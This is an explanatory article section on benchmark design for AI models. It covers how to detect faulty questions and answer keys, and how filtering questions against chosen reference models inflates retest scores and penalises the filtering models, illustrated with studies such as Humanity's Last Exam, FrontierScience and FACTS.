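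Cleaner sets of questions are now available. FutureHouse released a small set of chemistry and biology questions that it had vetted, and the exam's organisers later issued the 1,000-question HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. If most of the errors were removed from that set, models could still gain nearly all of the remaining 32 points. On the original exam, a score of 68% could have been much closer to the highest achievable score.

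### How to tell hard questions from faulty ones

When every model has failed a question, testing more models shows very little about whether it is hard or faulty until one succeeds. Benchmark builders who want to know sooner need other evidence that the question has an answer and that the scoring would accept it.

#### A working reference solution

For agent tasks, the easiest check is to run the author's solution. Of the 26 tasks with demonstrable faults in the Terminal-Bench records, this exposed 14. The check can miss faults because the author knows the answer in advance, and the solution may depend on information that the instructions leave out.

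Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, describes a task that involves processing invoices with misspelled entries. The task's writer knows which misspellings are in the data and writes a solution that catches exactly those. An agent might fail because it chose an equally sensible method that misses a few of them. Bercovich recommends that a reference solution run commands that reveal what is wrong before applying a fix, as an agent would have to. A solution that skips this investigation suggests that the task is unfair.

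A verifier can also be too strict about results that vary by chance. Bercovich wrote a task that involved training word2vec, a program that represents words as lists of numbers, and ran it 25 times. A well-trained model should complete an analogy with the word "king". Across the runs, "king" ranked anywhere from first to 40th among the candidates. A verifier that required a top-ten rank would have rejected some correct work.

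Reading the failed attempts helps find faults like these. Bercovich suggests running an agent five times and looking for what the failures have in common. In one case, GPT-5 kept opening files in nano, a simple text editor, and got stuck because it could not operate the editor. Such a failure is real, but it reveals little about the skill the task was meant to test.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose a more systematic experiment, which they have not yet run. A tester would give agents increasingly large hints and keep everything else the same. If a small hint turned failure into success, the original instructions might have lacked something essential. If agents needed a lot of guidance, the task would more likely be difficult.

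#### Independent solvers

A stronger check is to have someone else answer the question without seeing the key. Suppose a second expert tries the 145 questions from the worked example, and the builder keeps only those on which the expert and the key agree. If the expert answers 80% of the sound questions correctly and happens to match the key on 5% of the faulty ones, about 76 sound questions and two or three faulty ones remain, which reduces the faulty share from 34% to about 3%.

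The check removes 19 sound questions, which are probably among the hardest. The loss grows with the difficulty of the benchmark. If the expert could answer only 30% of the sound questions, the builder would lose 70% of them and the faulty share would still be about 8%. GPQA's builders could require agreement from two experts for their strictest subset because specialists got most of the questions right. That requirement is much harder to meet on a benchmark like FrontierMath, where one solver may need several hours or even days for each problem.

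#### Statistical audits

Once many models have answered a benchmark's questions, the pattern of their answers can point to wrong keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested this on seven multiple-choice and preference benchmarks, with 20,986 questions and 114 models. They used an extended version of the formula from item response theory:

*p* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

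Ability (*θ*), difficulty (*b*) and discrimination (*a*) are as before, and the two new terms set the curve's lower and upper limits. A very weak model matches the answer key with probability *c*, usually by guessing, and an extremely strong one matches it with probability *d*.

On a hard but sound question, the strongest models succeed more often than weaker ones, so *d* should be close to 1. On a question with a wrong key, weak models sometimes pick the keyed answer by luck, while strong models work out the right answer and are marked wrong. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice, with *d* fixed first at 1 and then at 0. They flagged a question if the second curve, which falls as ability rises, fitted the answers better.

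Of the 200 questions that the method ranked as most suspicious on these benchmarks, 95% had wrong keys. A much simpler approach, which ranks questions by how often the ten strongest models disagree with the key, reached 91.5%. Both figures depend on GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for each side and then judged whether the key was wrong. Land and Bikel acknowledge that it sometimes accepted a key when the question had no clear best answer.

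Statistical audits are least useful for the questions that a failure filter selects, because when every model fails a question, there is no difference between weak and strong models to analyse. The method also needs many models. With all 114, 98% of the 100 most suspicious questions had wrong answer keys, but with only seven, the figure fell to 71%. Humanity's Last Exam had at most six reference models for each question.

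However, even six models can provide a clue if the builder looks at which wrong answers they gave. If six models guessed at random among the four options marked wrong on a five-option question, they would all choose the same one only about once in 1,000 times. When they all agree, the key may well be wrong. Land and Bikel treat unanimous disagreement with a key as a warning sign by itself.

Models can also agree on an answer because they share a misconception. Land and Bikel analysed 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, whose answers experts had checked with unusual care, and the method flagged six of them. On these six, the weaker models answered almost at random, while the stronger ones tended to choose the same plausible wrong option. GPQA's writers had designed such options to mislead people without specialist knowledge. Land and Bikel therefore recommend that people review the flagged questions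 before anyone changes the answer key.

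## Whether filtering against chosen models distorts comparisons

Keeping only the questions that chosen models fail can distort scores even when every question is sound. A chosen model may fail a question through bad luck and get it right the next time, which raises its score without any progress. It may also fail because of a weakness that other models of equal ability don't share, in which case the filter puts it at a disadvantage against them.

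### Scores that rise on a second attempt

Suppose a benchmark builder drafts 1,000 questions. A model can never solve 500 of them and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others on any attempt, so it scores about 25%. The builder runs the model once and keeps only the questions it gets wrong, which are the 500 it can never solve and about 250 of the others. If the builder then runs the same model again on these 750 questions, it solves about 125, or 17%. Its score on those questions has risen from zero to 17%, although neither the model nor the questions have changed.

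Requiring several failures reduces the effect:

| Failures required | Drafts kept | Kept questions that the model can sometimes solve | Score on a new attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 63% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 52% | 3% | 1.5% |

In general, if *p* is the model's chance of solving a question and the filter requires *k* failures, the expected score on a new attempt is:

retest score = [average of *p*(1 − *p*)^*k*] / [average of (1 − *p*)^*k*]

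Both averages cover all the draft questions. The retest score is highest when the model solves many questions only some of the time, and zero when it always gives the same answers.

Inconsistent answers are common. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a scientific simulator, reports four runs of GPT-5.1 on the same 200 multiple-choice questions. The model got 42 right every time and 40 wrong every time, and its result on the other 118 (59%) changed between runs. If it succeeded on half of its attempts at those 118, a filter that removed the questions it got right on one attempt would keep about 99. The model would score between 22% and 30% on those 99 on a new attempt.

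The same effect explains how o1 scored 8.0% on Humanity's Last Exam after Phan and colleagues had filtered against it. A later model that scored 8% would have shown no progress over o1.

Chance alone does not favor one model over another if the builder scores all of them in new runs. In the example above, another model with the same chance of solving each question would also score 17%. Using the filtering run as the baseline overstates later progress. If the next model scores 20%, it appears to have gained 20 points over the 0% in the filtering run, but the gain over the 17% in the new run is only 3 points.

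### Equal models with different mistakes

Filtering can also put the chosen model at a disadvantage against other models, and new runs do not remove this distortion. Suppose models A and B each solve 50 of 100 draft questions, 40 of which they both solve, and each model gets the same results on every run. If the builder keeps only the 50 questions that A fails, B solves ten of them and scores 20%, while A scores zero. Filtering against B would reverse the result. Even a weaker model that solved only 30 of the draft questions would beat A if five of those were questions that A failed.

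In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued that collecting questions that fool a particular reference model, as projects such as Dynabench were starting to do, is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer mistakes than the reference model or just by making different ones, because the test may not include the questions it newly gets wrong. They worried that this would encourage researchers to build models that are "different without being better", for example by avoiding the reference model's training data.

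Bowman and Dahl also pointed out that a filter can remove whole skills from a test. For example, if the reference model has mastered negation, few questions about negation will survive, and a later model that handles negation badly will lose almost no points. They preferred larger or harder tests that cover the full range of a task. They accepted that finding a model's failures could be useful in a competition where people try to fool several systems and compare how hard each one is to fool.

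A recent experiment shows that a model can easily look better on a filtered test just by differing from the model used to filter it. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict what short computer programs would print. The test consisted of 889 programs that the original model had got wrong in all four attempts. After one round of training, four versions of the model averaged about 13% on this test, compared with 1.3% for the original. On 2,340 new programs that had not been filtered this way, the average rose only from 8.3% to 8.7%.

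The original model answered only 12 questions correctly on the first exam, so the trained versions could gain credit for new successes but lose it on at most 12 questions. Schröder concludes that selection produced most of the apparent gain. It probably did not produce all of it, because the new exam also drew on 78 program templates instead of 25. Two further rounds of training did raise scores on the new exam, to 13.8% and then 16.7%.

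Schröder also repeated some of the training with the same data but a different random seed. The repeats had about the same average accuracy as the originals, but in each pair, one was right and the other wrong on 90 to 144 of the 2,340 questions. If two training runs of the same small model can differ this much, models from different companies probably differ more.

### The experiments of 2021

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured these effects with 18 language models and four existing tests. Two tests involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, and two used multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The team used each model in turn as the filter. They took the model's internal representations of the questions, trained many simple classifiers on them, and removed questions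 that most of the classifiers got right. They then repeated the process on the remaining questions.

Stronger filters lowered scores for almost every model. On MNLI, one of the sentence tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter, especially on the two sentence tests. Some of this was noise, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge, because the scores were packed between 35% and 45%, where a few questions can change the order. But noise would move a mid-ranked model up about as often as down. When they filtered a test against a model and then scored that model on it, all but the weakest fell several places, and none rose.

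They found signs of the same penalty in tests that people had written to fool a model. One such test, ANLI, targeted RoBERTa-large in its second and third rounds. Most models scored at about chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-large scored well below it. Random guessing should produce a score at chance, so a lower score suggests that the selection favored questions on which the model was confidently wrong. They had only a few such tests to examine and drew no firm conclusion.

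Phang and colleagues recommended testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering models to measure a test's difficulty. They also suggested filtering with a varied group of models, which might spread the penalty more evenly. They found that stronger filters also kept more of the questions on which human annotators disagreed, a problem that using a varied group would not fix.

These models were small by today's standards, and researchers trained them on examples of each task before testing. Benchmark builders now usually put the questions directly to general-purpose models and discard any that the models answer correctly. The penalties may differ in size from those in 2021, but the reason for them still applies.

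Humanity's Last Exam roughly followed the advice to use several models, with reference models from three companies. xAI's Grok 2, which the organisers did not use as a filter, scored 3.0% on the exam, between GPT-4o's 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 4.1%. Being outside the filter apparently gave Grok 2 no large advantage, though scores this close to zero are weak evidence.

### A test with one model left out

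Huang and colleagues checked directly for a penalty when they built their questions about everyday life in Taiwan. They used six of their seven reference models to select questions, keeping those that at least one of the six got wrong, and then scored the seventh. They report this test for six of the seven models.

Four mid-ranked models scored within 3 points of the average for the models used to filter the questions. The two strongest scored above it, gemma-4-31B by 5.1 points and Mistral-Large-675B by 20.7. Most of Mistral's lead came from its ability, since it was already about 12.5 points ahead of the others on the full set of 2,665 questions. Removing the questions that the other six all got right spread the same lead in correct answers over fewer questions, which accounts for nearly 20 of the 20.7 points.

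The ranking also held, except that two nearly tied models swapped places. Nemotron-Super-120B led Gemma-3-27B by 0.8 points on the full set and trailed it by 0.2 points when each was left out, which is well within random error.

The same results show how much being in the pool lowers a model's score. The second column below is calculated from the number of questions that entered the benchmark only because that model failed them.

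| Model | Questions only it failed | Score when left out | Score as a pool member | Cost of membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 17 | 75.4% | 74.6% | 0.8 points |
| gemma-4-31B | 63 | 61.3% | 59.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 97 | 56.3% | 53.1% | 3.2 points |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 53 | 56.1% | 54.3% | 1.8 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74 | 54.2% | 51.8% | 2.4 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 191 | 52.9% | 46.9% | 6.0 points |

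The penalty for being used in the selection is small for most models but would matter in a close comparison. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in the selection, and it tied with gemma-4 at 59.0%. They present the tie as evidence that filtering preserved the ranking. On the full set, however, gemma-4 led by 1.9 points (73.9% to 72.0%), and its penalty was 2.3 points. The difference is too small to rule out chance, but one would expect a tie if the filter had slightly penalised gemma-4.

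#### What the test leaves open

This filter removed only the 969 questions that all seven models answered correctly. Each model lost the same number of correct answers, so their ranking could not change.

If a benchmark keeps only questions that every reference model failed, those models all score near zero, and the earlier differences between their scores disappear. A model outside that group has an advantage because it still gets credit for any remaining questions it can answer. Huang and colleagues' results don't include an estimate of how large that advantage would be.

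Leave-one-out tests also provide little evidence about new kinds of model. All seven reference models were open-weight, and leaving one out tests only whether the other six can substitute for it. A more demanding check would run models with different training or methods on both the full and the filtered set. Huang and colleagues did this with only one model. Their finding that the band expired within seven weeks doesn't show whether filtering distorts comparisons, since a good new model would exceed the band either way.

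*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) gives a clearer warning about stronger models, although it filtered out questions that could be guessed from their answer options, instead of filtering by difficulty. Ovcharov took 11,990 four-option questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges, showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options in eight random orders, and removed each question for which it chose the right option at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4% with the question hidden. This is below the 25% expected from guessing, like the below-chance scores on ANLI.

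GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same options without seeing the questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored far above chance. Most of the other models that Ovcharov tested scored within about 3 points of what their preference for certain option positions would produce. The filter therefore removed the clues that Haiku could use but left others that only the strongest models could use.

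Other models shared some of Haiku's weaknesses, though. On questions the filter rejected, eleven of twelve other models scored between 51.8% and 78.9% without seeing the question, each well above its result on the questions the filter kept. Models thus share many successes and failures, so a filter built with one affects the others, but a stronger model may have abilities that the filter never tested.

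### A developer that filters against its own models

The risk of an unfair comparison is easiest to see when a developer builds a benchmark with its own models and then ranks them against competitors. OpenAI did this with FrontierScience, a set of expert-written science questions. Contributors had to change any Olympiad-style question that an internal OpenAI model answered correctly, and they discarded or substantially changed any research question on which a model scored highly (Wang, Lin and colleagues, *FrontierScience*, 2026).

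Wang and colleagues expect the benchmark to be biased against those internal models. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) describes it as "somewhat biased". Neither estimates the size of the bias. BIG-Bench Extra Hard carried a similar risk because its developers tested every draft task on two Google models.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 nevertheless came first on the 100 published Olympiad-style questions, with 77%, against 76% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A one-point gap on 100 questions is far too small to rank the two models. GPT-5.2's real lead may be larger if the filter put it at a disadvantage, but readers do not know how closely it resembles the internal models. A larger gap in Gemini's favor would have been harder to interpret, because it could have come from ability or from the filter.

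The filter also did not keep the starting score low, perhaps partly because GPT-5.2 was allowed to reason at length. It scored 67.5% at its lowest tested effort and 77.1% at its highest, so at full effort it might correctly answer a question that an OpenAI model got wrong during filtering.

One way to look for bias is to compare models that differ mainly in whether the builders used them as filters. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept harmful questions that models from at least two of five families had refused to answer. Since refusing is the safe response, this filter could favor those families instead of penalizing them. The builders found a large difference between the five families and three outside models, but they attribute it to the strength of the Claude and GPT models. That explanation is plausible, so comparing families is a weak test. The builders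 also checked whether the exact version used as a filter outscored other models in its family, which is a better test because models in one family have more in common.

### Filtering with models outside the comparison

Google tried to avoid the problem in FACTS Parametric, a benchmark of factual questions that models must answer from memory. The team wanted to compare commercial models, so they filtered with five open-weight models instead (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). They started with questions that reflected what many people wanted to know. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and proposed an answer to each, and the team kept the questions whose answers Wikipedia supported.

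The five open-weight models then tried the questions without web search. Cheng and colleagues kept only the questions on which all five disagreed with Gemini's proposed answer. Three people checked each remaining question and answer, and corrected or discarded faulty ones. The finished set has 2,104 questions.

The resulting scores for 15 commercial models ran from 15.8% for Grok 4 Fast to 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. This range separates the models well, and none of them scored near zero merely because the builder had selected questions it failed. The drawback was limited headroom, since the best model started at 76%. A builder cannot get frontier models to score near zero by filtering only with weaker ones.

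Using different models makes a direct penalty unlikely but does not guarantee that the filter affects every company equally. Google and OpenAI also release open-weight models, which may share weaknesses with their commercial ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro also proposed the original answers and graded the final responses, which might matter more. Cheng and colleagues checked the grading against a panel that included OpenAI and xAI models and got the same ranking. That check does not cover the choice of questions, which depended on Gemini finding an answer supported by Wikipedia.

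#### The same suite with a Gemini filter

By contrast, Cheng and colleagues used Google's own models to filter FACTS Search, a companion benchmark for models that can use a search engine. The writers of some of the questions had to check that Gemini 1.5 could not answer them even with web search. The team later removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, to ensure that the questions required a search tool.

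Gemini 2.5 Flash came last of the 15 models on FACTS Search, with 60.0%, but placed second, sixth and ninth on the suite's other three benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro came 13th on FACTS Search and first or second on each of the others. Flash's last place fits the penalty that Phang and colleagues found when they scored a model on a test filtered against that model. Pro's low rank would also fit if the penalty extends to a model's close relatives, but Phang and colleagues reported no finding on that.

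Neither result proves the filter was responsible, because searching the web is a different skill from recalling facts or describing an image, and the Gemini 2.5 models may have been worse at it. Any penalty did not stop a newer model from the same family, Gemini 3 Pro, from coming first on FACTS Search with 83.8%. Cheng and colleagues could distinguish a filter effect from a real weakness by filtering the original questions again with another company's model and checking whether the two Gemini 2.5 models rise in the ranking.
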